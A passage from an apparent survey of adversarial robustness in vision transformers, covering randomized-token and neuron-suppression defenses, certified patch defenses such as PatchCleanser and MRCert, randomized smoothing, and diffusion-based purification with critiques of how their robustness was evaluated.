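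In one example, Guo and colleagues compare three ways of disturbing the same 10% of a photograph's patches. A small ViT began with 63.8% confidence in the correct class. Adding heavy noise on top of the patches lowered this to 61.3%, replacing them with noise lowered it to 17.3%, and five steps of PGD lowered it to 3.1%. The group therefore uses hidden patches as a stand-in for attacked ones, which take more computation to produce.

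### ReiT: random tokens inside attention

ReiT tries to make the attacker's gradients unreliable. Gong, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Entangled Tokens for Adversarially Robust Vision Transformer*, add a random token r to the input of each attention step. The real tokens' attention weights stay as they were, because the softmax leaves r out. The random token contributes a separate term to the output for token i:

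output = yᵢ + (qᵢ · kᵣ) vᵣ

Here yᵢ is the ordinary attention output, qᵢ is the token's query, and kᵣ and vᵣ are the random token's key and value. If the dot product is 0.2, the model adds a fifth of vᵣ to the token's output. The key and value both grow in proportion to the size of r, so doubling r makes the added term four times as large. Quadrupling r from its recommended size lowered DeiT-T's clean accuracy from 80.7% to 60.2%.

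During training, ReiT draws a token r at random. At deployment, it draws one random token and computes a second that is "entangled" with the first, so the two should give an attacker dissimilar gradients. Each attention head then uses one of the two tokens, which allows 2⁹⁶ combinations in a model with 12 blocks of 8 heads.

Among studies of these methods, only Gong and colleagues report results under the full AutoAttack, and only they combine their change to attention with adversarial training. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalizes differences between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images.

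| Model and training | PGD, no ReiT | PGD, ReiT | AutoAttack, no ReiT | AutoAttack, ReiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, PGD | 51.51% | 52.86% | 47.65% | 49.70% |
| DeiT-T, PGD | 49.33% | 50.07% | 45.54% | 50.39% |
| DeiT-S, TRADES | 53.09% | 53.84% | 49.13% | 55.03% |
| Swin-S, TRADES | 45.11% | 45.38% | 41.21% | 48.07% |

The large gains under AutoAttack may be overstated, because three of the four models with ReiT did better under AutoAttack than under ordinary PGD. AutoAttack should be the stronger test, as it was on all four models without ReiT. The cause is probably randomness, since an image that fools the model with one set of random tokens may not fool it with the next, and standard AutoAttack doesn't average over these draws. The lower of the two figures is the better upper limit on robust accuracy, and using it reduces Swin-S's possible gain from 6.9 points to 4.2.

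The gains under PGD in the table are at most 1.35 points, while the standard deviation across repeated runs of ReiT was 0.7 to 1 point. Gong and colleagues don't report an attack that averages its gradient over many random tokens, so it is uncertain how much of ReiT's benefit would persist against such an attack.

ReiT provided almost no protection without adversarial training. A normally trained ViT-S had 0% accuracy under PGD with or without ReiT, and 0.32% under AutoAttack with ReiT. ReiT raised the same model's accuracy under DeepFool from 0.7% to 14.1%. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that produces an error, so its images lie just past the boundary between two classes, and a little randomness can push them back. An attacker could avoid this by making a slightly larger change. Unlike FViT, which uses random noise to obtain a certificate, ReiT doesn't guarantee a correct answer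 for any image.

### NeuroShield-ViT: weakening the neurons an attack uses

Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, followed 500 pairs of clean and attacked images through a ViT-Base to find where in the network a small perturbation becomes a wrong answer. Their attack changes an image until its class token resembles that of a different image, the target. In the first three of the 12 layers, the clean and attacked tokens stayed very similar. They moved apart gradually in the next six layers and sharply in the last three, where the attacked image's class token came to resemble the target's.

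NeuroShield-ViT finds the neurons responsible by multiplying each neuron's value by its gradient and adding up the results over the image patches. It selects neurons that rank near the top for attacked images but not for clean ones, then multiplies their values by a small factor, usually 0.1, without changing the model's weights.

Weakening these neurons in only the first layer restored most of the accuracy, but doing so in only the last few layers had almost no effect. On 100 ImageNet classes, the full defense raised ViT-Base's accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 11.7% to 71.3% and lowered its clean accuracy from 88.0% to 85.7%.

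Islam and colleagues used three standard gradient attacks on 200 images per dataset, but didn't test an attacker who knew the defense. They report no results for AutoAttack or for an attack computed through the altered network. Keeping 71% against an attacker who knew the defense would be remarkable for a ViT without adversarial training. The altered network still has gradients, so PGD could follow them and rely on different neurons. The perturbations they tested may have been too specific to the original model to survive a small change to it, as often happens when an attack transfers poorly.

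The PGD test also seems weak. It left the undefended model with 11.7% accuracy after 100 steps, while ordinary PGD at 4/255 reduces the accuracy of such models to about zero. Islam and colleagues don't state their perturbation budget. They report that NeuroShield-ViT far outperforms an adversarially trained model, which reached 27.5% accuracy in the same test. But they trained that model on only about 200 pairs of images, so the result is weak evidence about adversarial training on a full dataset. They didn't test NeuroShield-ViT on an adversarially trained model.

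### FDT: choosing tokens as the eye chooses where to look

The human eye sees fine detail only near the center of its gaze and moves to take in a scene. In July 2026, Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, built a ViT loosely based on this. Their Foveated Dynamic Transformer (FDT) changes each block in two ways:

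1. The foveation module computes queries, keys and values from three versions of the tokens. One is the original, and convolutions produce the other two from progressively larger neighborhoods. Each version supplies a third of the entries.
2. The fixation module gives every token two scores, for "keep" and "skip". Only tokens with a higher "keep" score go through attention and the small network. The others pass to the next block unchanged, where the model may select them again.

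A penalty during training keeps the average share of selected tokens near a chosen budget. With a budget of 50%, FDT used 35% less computation than DeiT-S and was slightly more accurate on clean images. Akkaya and colleagues trained both models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, without attacked images.

They report that FDT is 27% more robust to attack than DeiT-S. This is a relative gain, from an average accuracy of 26.3% to 33.3% across 12 attacks and a test with random noise. For the attacks alone, the average rises from 22.3% to 29.7%. An average over attacks also overstates robustness, because a real attacker would use whichever works best. The table includes a momentum attack and one of the improved PGD versions from AutoAttack, both with a budget of 8/255.

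| Model | Clean | Natural corruptions | Average of 13 tests | Momentum | Improved PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 80.9% | 56.0% | 26.3% | 0.9% | 8.9% |
| FDT, 20% budget | 75.4% | 48.2% | 45.9% | 16.6% | 46.7% |
| FDT, 50% budget | 81.9% | 57.8% | 33.3% | 3.1% | 15.2% |
| FDT, 100% budget | 84.5% | 62.9% | 32.5% | 2.5% | 7.1% |

The model with a 50% budget therefore had at most 3.1% robust accuracy at 8/255. The improved PGD lowered accuracy less than the momentum attack did on all four models, which suggests that its ten steps were too few or its settings were poor. Akkaya and colleagues ran both of AutoAttack's PGD versions but not all four of its attacks.

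Models that select fewer tokens are less accurate on corrupted images but more accurate under attack. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that selection filters out irrelevant features, but the apparent robustness to attack may also come from the selection step blocking the attacks. Choosing the higher of two scores has no useful gradient, so PGD can't compute how to make the model select different tokens. This affects more of the image when the model selects fewer tokens.

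During training, FDT replaces the choice with a version that has usable gradients, but Akkaya and colleagues turned this version off when they generated the attacks. Running the same attacks with it turned on would show how much of the gain at low budgets is real. They also didn't train FDT on attacked images, so nobody knows whether the gain would add to that of adversarial training.

Selecting tokens gives the attacker another target. As with A-ViT and AdaViT, an attacker could try to make the model keep every token. The training penalty doesn't limit how many tokens the model keeps at deployment. Processing all of them would raise the 50% model's computation by about 54%, from 3.01 to 4.63 billion multiply-and-add operations.

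## Certified defenses: proving that no allowed change alters the answer

The tests of NeuroShield-ViT and FDT don't show whether a better attack would succeed. For a given image and a limit on how much it can be changed, a certified defense proves that no change within the limit alters the model's answer. The proof covers attacks not yet invented and holds even if the attacker knows the weights and the defense.

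Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model both classifies correctly and certifies. Accuracy under real attacks is usually higher, because a defense can fail to prove that an image is safe even when no successful attack on it exists.

### A vote among vertical strips

In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) defend against adversarial patches with a method that Levine and Feizi had developed for CNNs. For an image 224 pixels wide, the defense makes 224 copies, one for each column. Each copy shows only a vertical strip, usually 19 pixels wide, that starts at that column and wraps around the edge of the image if needed. The model classifies each copy, and the defense returns the most common class.

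The proof counts how many votes an adversarial patch can change. A strip of width b overlaps a patch of width m if it starts anywhere from b − 1 columns before the patch to the patch's last column, which gives m + b − 1 starting positions. A 32-pixel patch therefore touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips. The other 174 copies contain no attacked pixels, so their votes stay the same. At worst, the attacker turns 50 votes for the winner into votes for the runner-up, which cuts the lead by 100. The prediction is certified if

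n₁ > n₂ + 2(m + b − 1)

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the top two classes.

Suppose the vote is 170 to 40, with the other 14 votes spread over other classes. The lead is 130, and the worst attack flips 50 votes, leaving it at 120 to 90, so the image passes. If the vote is 150 to 60, the lead is 90 and the worst attack would reverse it to 100 to 110. The image fails, though a real patch might not flip all 50 votes. The calculation doesn't use the patch's height, so the same certificate covers a band 32 pixels wide and as tall as the image.

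### Why ViTs suit the method

The vote works only if the model can recognize an object from a narrow strip of the image. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned models on such strips and found that ViT-S was up to 12% more accurate on them than ResNet-50. They attribute this to attention, which can focus on the visible strip, while a CNN also has to process the hidden pixels.

A ViT can also skip the hidden regions. A 19-pixel strip overlaps two or three columns of image patches, so the model needs only 28 or 42 of its 196 image tokens. The position embeddings still encode where those tokens came from, and dropping the rest barely affects accuracy. The table gives ImageNet results for a 32-pixel adversarial patch, which covers about 2% of the image.

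| Model | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no defense | 76.1% | – | 0.67 |
| ViT-B, no defense | 81.8% | – | 0.95 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 |
| ViT-B | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |
| ViT-B, 37-pixel strips | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 |
| ViT-B, every tenth strip | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 |

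ViT-S is similar in size to ResNet-50, but it certifies 13 percentage points more images and runs about ten times faster. Widening the strips to 37 pixels raises the required lead from 100 to 136 votes, but certified accuracy hardly changes because the individual votes become more accurate. Using only every tenth strip reduces the running time to about five times that of an undefended ResNet-50.

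### PatchCleanser: masking the image twice

Strip voting lowers clean accuracy because no copy shows the whole object. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, hide a small part of the image instead. Their defense normally uses 36 square masks, placed so that at least one completely covers the adversarial patch wherever it is. For a 32-pixel patch, each mask is 64 pixels wide. The defense has four steps:

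1. Classify the image under each mask. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each masked copy whose label differs from the majority, and add every mask in turn as a second mask.
3. If a minority label stays the same under all the second masks, return it.
4. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

An image is certified if the model classifies its clean version correctly under every pair of masks. The defense then can't return a wrong label at any step. In step 1, the mask that covers the patch gives the correct label, so the labels can't all agree on a wrong one. In step 3, one of the second masks covers the patch and gives the correct label, so a wrong minority label can't pass. Step 4 could return a wrong label only if the correct one were in the minority, but the correct label would already have passed step 3.

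With a ViT-B/16, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the undefended model, and 62.1% certified accuracy against a 32-pixel patch. With a ResNet, certified accuracy was 53.0%. The ViT took 672 milliseconds per image. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy was only 44.3%.

PatchCleanser depends on a model that tolerates masks, so later work changed how that model is trained. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) replaced randomly placed masks with pairs of masks chosen by a quick search for those that raise the loss most. Against a patch covering 3% of the image, this raised a ViT's certified accuracy from 58.1% to 62.3% and lowered its clean accuracy from 83.1% to 82.0%.

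The effect can be much larger on other data. In November 2026, *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* reported that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic-sign images with two normally trained CNNs. Training on masked images raised these rates to 53.5% and 60.0%. Under real adversarial patches, the retrained systems were 80.9% and 85.7% accurate. Those patches targeted the undefended models, so an attacker who adapted to the defense could lower the accuracy, but not below the certified rates.

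*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher certified accuracy of 75.5% for a ViT against a 2% patch, but its proof is incomplete. The defense classifies masked copies of the image in a single round, with the masks arranged so that exactly six cover any possible patch. If the labels disagree and one class appears exactly six times, the defense returns that class; otherwise it returns the majority. The theorems show that the masks cover the patch, but not that this rule picks the right class. Suppose the six copies with the patch covered get the correct label, and the attacker leaves a seventh copy correct while giving all the others one wrong label. The correct class now appears seven times, so the defense returns the wrong majority label, which a valid certificate would have to rule out.

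### Certifying an image that may already be attacked

PatchCleanser's certificate applies to clean, labeled test images. In use, the operator has no label and doesn't know whether someone has already altered the image. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that earlier masking defenses can't certify an image once a patch has changed the model's prediction. Certification requires the model's predictions on all masked copies to match its prediction on the unmasked image, but the model predicts the true label when the mask covers the patch.

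MRCert applies up to four masks and certifies an attacked image if the label under some first mask stays the same under every combination of three more. The proof assumes the image is either clean or contains a single patch. The table compares ViT defenses on ImageNet against a 32-pixel patch. Its last column gives the share of clean images that a defense could still certify after any such attack. PatchCURE lets developers trade certified robustness against accuracy and speed. VOT is a voting defense related to Salman and colleagues' method.

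| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Still certifiable after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip voting (2021) | 69.3% | 38.3% | not reported |
| PatchCleanser (2021) | 83.9% | 62.1% | impossible |
| PatchCleanser, Saha and colleagues' training (2023) | 82.0% | 63.1% | impossible |
| PatchCURE (2023) | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| VOT (2024) | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| MRCert (2026) | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

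The highest certified accuracy in the table dates from 2023, and MRCert's contribution is shown in the last column. In a test on 500 images with real 32-pixel patches, MRCert certified 24.8% of the successfully attacked images, while PatchCURE certified none. PatchCURE returned the correct label more often, on 62.2% of the images compared with MRCert's 49.0%, but gave the operator no way to know which labels to trust.

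Some defenses only guarantee a warning. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, a detector called Minority Reports reached up to 74.3% certified accuracy with the same masks as PatchCleanser. However, an attacker can trigger the warning on purpose and leave the system without an answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) found that, for several such detectors, the gap between the certified share and the success rate against real patches was smaller on ImageNet than on traffic signs.

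### Randomized smoothing for small changes to every pixel

A slight change to the whole image touches every strip and extends beyond every mask, so it needs a different proof. Randomized smoothing, the vote among noisy copies, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every color value. If the winning class has probability p, no change with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee of this kind.

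Changing the image by δ shifts all its noisy copies by δ. In the worst case, the classifier's region for the winning class ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The class's probability then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R.

With color values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 give R = 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows much larger changes. Changing all 150,528 values by 4/255 produces an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, which this certificate doesn't cover. Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the guarantee also depends on sampling. If all of 100,000 noisy copies agree, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 3.8σ, which is still less than 6.1 when σ = 1.

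Ordinary classifiers do badly on images with this much noise. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) placed a trained denoiser in front of a pretrained ResNet-50 and raised its certified accuracy on ImageNet from 4% to between 31% and 33%, at an ℓ2 radius of about 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. Such a model learns to remove noise of many strengths from images that it has scaled by √α, where α depends on the noise level. The defense picks the level that satisfies

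σ² = (1 − α) / α

so σ = 0.5 corresponds to α = 0.8. It multiplies the noisy image by √α, denoises it and classifies the result. The proof treats the denoiser and classifier as one model, so it doesn't assume that the denoiser removes the attack. Diffusion models used without this vote offer no such proof. The system processed 825 images a second on an A100 graphics card, so 100,000 copies of one image would take about two minutes.

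Recent work has tried to raise certified accuracy or lower this cost:

- *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) beat diffusion-based smoothing at every radius on CIFAR-10, by up to 6.4 percentage points. It also did better on ImageNet, especially at large radii, with much less computation.
- *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found on ImageNet that extra denoising steps add randomness and lower clean accuracy.
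- *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trained the classifier on the denoiser's errors. On handwritten digits, this raised certified accuracy from 89.8% to 92.0% at a radius of 1.25.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports the largest gain, with a certified accuracy of 81.0% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method. But its method calculates the effect of noise through a linear approximation of the model, while standard smoothing makes no assumption about the function the model computes. Without a bound on the approximation error, the 81.0% is an estimate and lacks the guarantee that standard smoothing provides.

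### FViT: keeping the attention stable too

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, apply the same noise and denoising to ViTs to stabilize both the model's predictions and the attention people use to explain them. For every change within a radius R, the k image patches that receive the most attention in a faithful ViT (FViT) must largely stay the same, and the class probabilities must change by no more than a set amount.

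Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated the experiments and broadly confirmed that the method helps against PGD. However, they found a counterexample to the theorem that links the second condition to an unchanged prediction, and proved a corrected version with a strict inequality. They also judged the proof of another theorem insufficient because it relies on a criterion that the original paper never defines.

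The ordinary smoothing proof still applies to FViT's predictions if the model takes a vote over enough noisy copies of the input. Hu and colleagues suggest 100,000 copies, but Kurek and colleagues followed the published demonstration code and mostly used two. Two matching labels can't certify a prediction because, at 99.9% confidence, the probability of that label under noise could be as low as 3%. The replication is therefore evidence that FViT resists one attack, but it doesn't test the certificate. Even with so few copies, FViT used far more energy than the other methods in the study.

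### What the certificates leave out

A patch certificate holds only for patches up to the size the operator assumes. With 19-pixel strips, no vote can certify an image against a patch 94 pixels wide or more, because the required lead would reach all 224 votes. PatchCleanser can use larger masks, but its certified accuracy falls to 46.1% for a 64-pixel patch and 20.5% for a 112-pixel one.

The share of images that can be certified also depends on the shape and number of patches. On 500 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the image, but 49.8% against any rectangle of that area. They certified 45.8% against two squares of 1% each and 63.2% against one square of 2%. Defending against two patches requires correct predictions under four masks. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, neither VOT nor PatchCURE could certify any image against two patches of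 48 by 48 pixels.

Xiang and colleagues consider only attacks at deployment, but their proof also covers some backdoors. It holds for any content inside the patch, so a trigger that fits under one mask can't change the label of a certified image, even if the model has learned to respond to it. That would include BadViT's single-patch trigger, though they didn't test it. The proof doesn't cover SWARM's trigger, which changes the whole image, or many scattered copies of PASTA's trigger. It also applies only to the weights used to compute the certificate, so an operator would have to certify the model again if TrojViT flipped any bits in those weights.

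## Purification: cleaning the image before classification

Purification is meant to remove an attack from an image before classification. Recent methods mostly use a diffusion model, a type of image generator that some certified defenses also use as a denoiser. Unlike those defenses, a purifier usually cleans the image only once, which takes much less computation but provides no robustness guarantee.

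A purifier takes in an image and returns an image, so the same one can protect a ViT, a CNN or any other classifier without changing the classifier's weights. Unlike adversarial training, purification also doesn't require the operator to choose an attack to train against.

### DiffPure: adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture over many small steps, each of which removes a little noise. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used ready-made models of this kind in a defense called DiffPure. It has two stages:

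1. Add noise to the incoming image x, up to a chosen level.
2. Run the diffusion model backward from that level until no noise is left, and classify the result.

The noisy image is

x_noisy = √α x + √(1 − α) ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 (no noise) toward 0 (only noise). The full process has 1,000 steps. DiffPure normally goes through only the first 100 on CIFAR-10 and 150 on ImageNet.

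Diffusion models usually scale color values from −1 to 1. On this scale, an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can change each value by up to 0.063. The example also assumes that an object differs from its background by 1. The table shows how much of the attack's change and of this difference remains after the first stage.

| α | Size of the attack | Contrast of the object | Standard deviation of the noise |
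|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.063 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.060 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

In the first row, the noise is only half as large as the attack, so much of the attack remains. In the second, the noise is five times as large as the attack but only a third of the object's contrast. In the last, the noise is three times the contrast, so the diffusion model has to generate much of the picture and may produce a different object. An adversarial patch can change a value by as much as 2 on this scale, so moderate noise wouldn't hide it.

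Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as the noise increases, but this doesn't prove that the second stage returns the right image. They also proved that the distance between the purified image and the clean one is at most the size of the attack plus two terms that grow with the noise. This bound is lowest with no noise at all, when the "purified" image is just the attacked one, so it accounts for the harm of adding noise but not for the benefit.

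Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Noising steps | 100 | 120 | 140 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 92.4% | 91.0% | 89.5% | 87.9% |
| Robust accuracy | 42.2% | 44.5% | 48.4% | 49.0% |

The extra 50 steps raised robust accuracy by about 7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.5.

### What the attacker knows and can compute

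DiffPure's robustness depends heavily on whether the attacker knows about the purifier and can compute gradients through it. Nie and colleagues tested it with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. The system classified 67.8% of clean images correctly. When they ran AutoAttack on the classifier alone, as an attacker unaware of DiffPure would, accuracy was still 67.0%. An attack that only queried the complete system lowered accuracy to 62.9%, and AutoAttack with gradients through both the purifier and the classifier lowered it to 40.9%.

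An attacker might also know the purifier but not the classifier, for example if the operator uses a public diffusion model. Nie and colleagues tested this case on CIFAR-10 by making the diffusion model's output differ as much as possible from its input. The system kept 85.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% when the same attack method targeted the whole system.

Li, Sun and colleagues also found that purifiers do well against black-box attackers. They ran three query attacks and one transfer attack on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. DiffPure averaged 92.2% accuracy, compared with 81.4% for the best adversarially trained CNN. However, their transfer attack used an undefended classifier as the surrogate. The stronger transfer attack OPS fooled a system with DiffPure on most images, so keeping the purifier secret isn't reliable protection.

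The difficulty for a white-box attacker is computing a useful gradient. *DiffAttack* (2023), unrelated to the transfer attack of the same name, attributes the failure of earlier automated attacks to randomness, memory use, and gradients that vanish or explode.

**Randomness** means that the same image gives a different gradient on each run. Attackers average over several runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT):

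g = (1/K) Σₖ ∇ₓL(f(P(x, rₖ)), y)

Here P is the purifier, f is the classifier, and rₖ is the random noise in run k. Suppose the gradients for one pixel over five runs are 3, −2, 2, 1 and −1. Their average is 0.6, so the attack should raise the pixel's value, but an attacker who used only one of these runs, picked at random, would have a 40% chance of lowering it.

Computing a gradient the usual way takes a lot of memory because it stores the intermediate values from every denoising step. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation along the same path. The result is accurate only if the numerical errors in solving the equations are small. Gradient checkpointing instead stores a few of the intermediate values and recomputes the others when needed, which takes longer but gives the full gradient.

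**Vanishing gradients** result from multiplying the effects of many steps. If each of 100 steps shrank the gradient by 10%, only about 0.003% of it would remain.

An attacker can sidestep the last two problems with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the usual substitution for components with no usable gradient. The exact gradient with respect to the original image is

Jᵀg

where g is the gradient at the purified image and J describes how each purified value depends on each original one. For a purifier, BPDA replaces J with the identity matrix.

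The approximation is good only if the purifier makes small changes to the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that blurring and JPEG compression stay close to the identity, while diffusion purifiers make larger structured changes even to clean images. BPDA is therefore a weak test of DiffPure. With the same classifier on CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 81.4% accuracy under BPDA with EOT and 70.6% under AutoAttack with the adjoint method.

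### How DiffPure's score fell from 71% to 46%

Later researchers found that the adjoint method also produced a weak attack. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaced it with a surrogate process that approximates the gradient of the denoising steps more closely. Also in 2023, Chen and colleagues used checkpointing to compute the full gradient. Li, Sun and colleagues argue that this attack used too few steps or too few random runs, so they combined the full gradient with 200 steps of PGD and 20 runs per step. The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

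| Evaluation | Source of the gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues (2022) | Adjoint method | 71.3% |
| Chen and colleagues (2023) | Full gradient | 53.5% |
| Lee and Kim (2023) | Surrogate process | 51.1% |
| Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) | Full gradient, 200 steps, 20 runs | 45.8% |

Doubling either the steps or the runs didn't lower the last figure much. The attack takes a lot of compute, since 200 attack steps, each with 20 runs of 100 denoising steps, use the diffusion model 400,000 times per image. Ordinary PGD with EOT was also stronger than AutoAttack with EOT, so AutoAttack isn't the best standard test for randomized purifiers.

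The lower score of 45.8% reverses DiffPure's main result. In 2022, DiffPure seemed to beat the best comparable CNN adversarially trained without extra data by 4.7 points, but it now trails that model by about 21 points. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise treats the early gains as overestimated.

Randomness also seems less important under the new attack. When Nie and colleagues made the denoising stage deterministic, robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. Under the new attack, a similar change lowered it only from 45.8% to 41.2%. Much of the earlier difference probably came from the original attack's difficulty with random gradients.

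*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that diffusion purifiers mainly evade the attack's direction through randomness and have little ability to remove a perturbation. The paper tested this by also giving the attacker control over the randomness. This test separates the two effects, but it doesn't measure practical security because real attackers can't predict fresh random noise. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* mapped how purifiers respond to small changes and reached a compatible conclusion. The purifiers usually smoothed or redirected the perturbation and rarely restored the original image.

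### CGDMP: guiding the denoising

Later methods tried to steer the diffusion model toward the original image. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) describes GDMP, which uses the attacked image to guide denoising. GDMP reached 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, but 22.1% in a stronger test by Li, Sun and colleagues, where it scored well below DiffPure. The settings differ, but keeping the result close to the attacked image may also preserve some of the attack.

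*Diffusion Models Demand Contrastive Guidance for Adversarial Purification to Advance* (Bai, Huang et al., 2024) introduces CGDMP, which guides denoising with a contrastive loss. At each step, this loss favors similarity to the same image one step earlier and difference from the other images in the batch. The purified image therefore depends partly on the rest of the batch. The paper also derives a suitable noise level, but only for a simplified problem with two classes, a linear classifier and a perfect diffusion model.

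The CGDMP paper reports 82.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 70.6% for DiffPure. The 82.8% figure is doubtful because CGDMP's robust accuracy was lower, at 77.1%, when the attacker had no gradients through the purifier. An attacker who has those gradients can ignore them, so a properly run attack shouldn't do worse with them than without them. The guidance may have made the gradients misleading. In the test without them, DiffPure scored 77.9%, so the guidance brought no improvement there.

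Ma and colleagues describe CGDMP as tailored to ViTs, but it uses neither image patches nor attention, and most of its tests used CNNs.

### ADBM: a direct path back to the clean image

DiffPure relies on noise to make attacked and clean images look alike, because its diffusion model was trained only on clean ones. Li, Sun and colleagues instead fine-tune the diffusion model to remove both the noise and the attack, and call the result an Adversarial Diffusion Bridge Model (ADBM).

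An ordinary diffusion model learns to predict the noise ε in a noisy image. At ADBM's highest noise level, the input also contains an attack δ, and the model learns a different target:

input = √α (x + δ) + √(1 − α) ε

target = ε + √(α / (1 − α)) δ

With α = 0.9, the target is ε + 3δ. Denoising multiplies the prediction by √(1 − α), or 0.316, and subtracts the result from the input. A perfect prediction would therefore remove 0.316ε + 0.949δ, which is all of the noise and the attack in the input. The training images contain less of the attack at lower noise levels, and none at the end of the path.

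Li, Sun and colleagues create each δ by running three PGD steps that make the classifier misclassify the purified image. The classifier's weights stay fixed, so this amounts to adversarial training of the purifier. Fine-tuning takes about a tenth as many steps as training the original diffusion model. They prove that a model with zero training loss could restore the clean image in a single step. A real model can't reach zero loss, because different clean images can produce the same noisy one.

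The next table compares defenses for a large CNN on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained model and ADBM were both trained only on ℓ∞ attacks. Li, Sun and colleagues tested the adversarially trained model with AutoAttack and the purifiers with PGD with EOT.

| Defense | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (2023) | 93.3% | 70.7% | 29.0% | 8.5% |
| GDMP | 93.2% | 22.1% | 35.7% | 28.7% |
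| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 60.8% | 44.3% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 63.3% | 49.6% |

Adversarial training beats ADBM by 23 points when the attacker must stay within the ℓ∞ budget. If the attacker can choose among the three norms, the adversarially trained model keeps at most 8.5% and ADBM at most 47.7%. The case for purification is therefore strongest when the defender doesn't know what form an attack will take.

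### One step instead of 150

DiffPure is too slow for many uses. On a V100 graphics card, ResNet-50 took 0.062 seconds to classify an ImageNet image without purification and 17.1 seconds with 150 denoising steps. Purification takes nearly all of that time, so a ViT would need about as long. Each step takes roughly 0.11 seconds, so a single step of the same diffusion model would bring the total to about 0.18 seconds, about three times as long as the classifier takes alone.

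Fewer steps need not cost much robustness. With a deterministic sampler, ADBM kept 47.7% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack with five steps and 45.7% with one. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) built a method called OSCP for a single step:

purified image = D(f(E(x), t))

The encoder E compresses the image into a latent representation, f adds noise up to level t and removes it in one step, and the decoder D turns the result back into pixels. Training f on both adversarial and Gaussian noise adapts it to attacked images, and a separate non-text control signal guides the purification.

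A faster purifier is also faster to attack. Against a one-step purifier, the attack with 200 PGD steps and 20 runs uses the diffusion model 4,000 times per image instead of 400,000. The gradient also passes through far fewer operations, which removes most of the memory problem. Defenders therefore can't rely on heavy computation to deter attacks on a fast purifier, but researchers can at least test it properly.

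### Results on transformers and CNNs

The table gives ImageNet results at 4/255, listing transformers first. The last column shows whether the attacker had gradients through the purifier. Nie and colleagues ran the tests in which the attacker had them, and Bai, Huang and colleagues ran the others.

| Classifier | Purifier | Clean | Robust | Purifier gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
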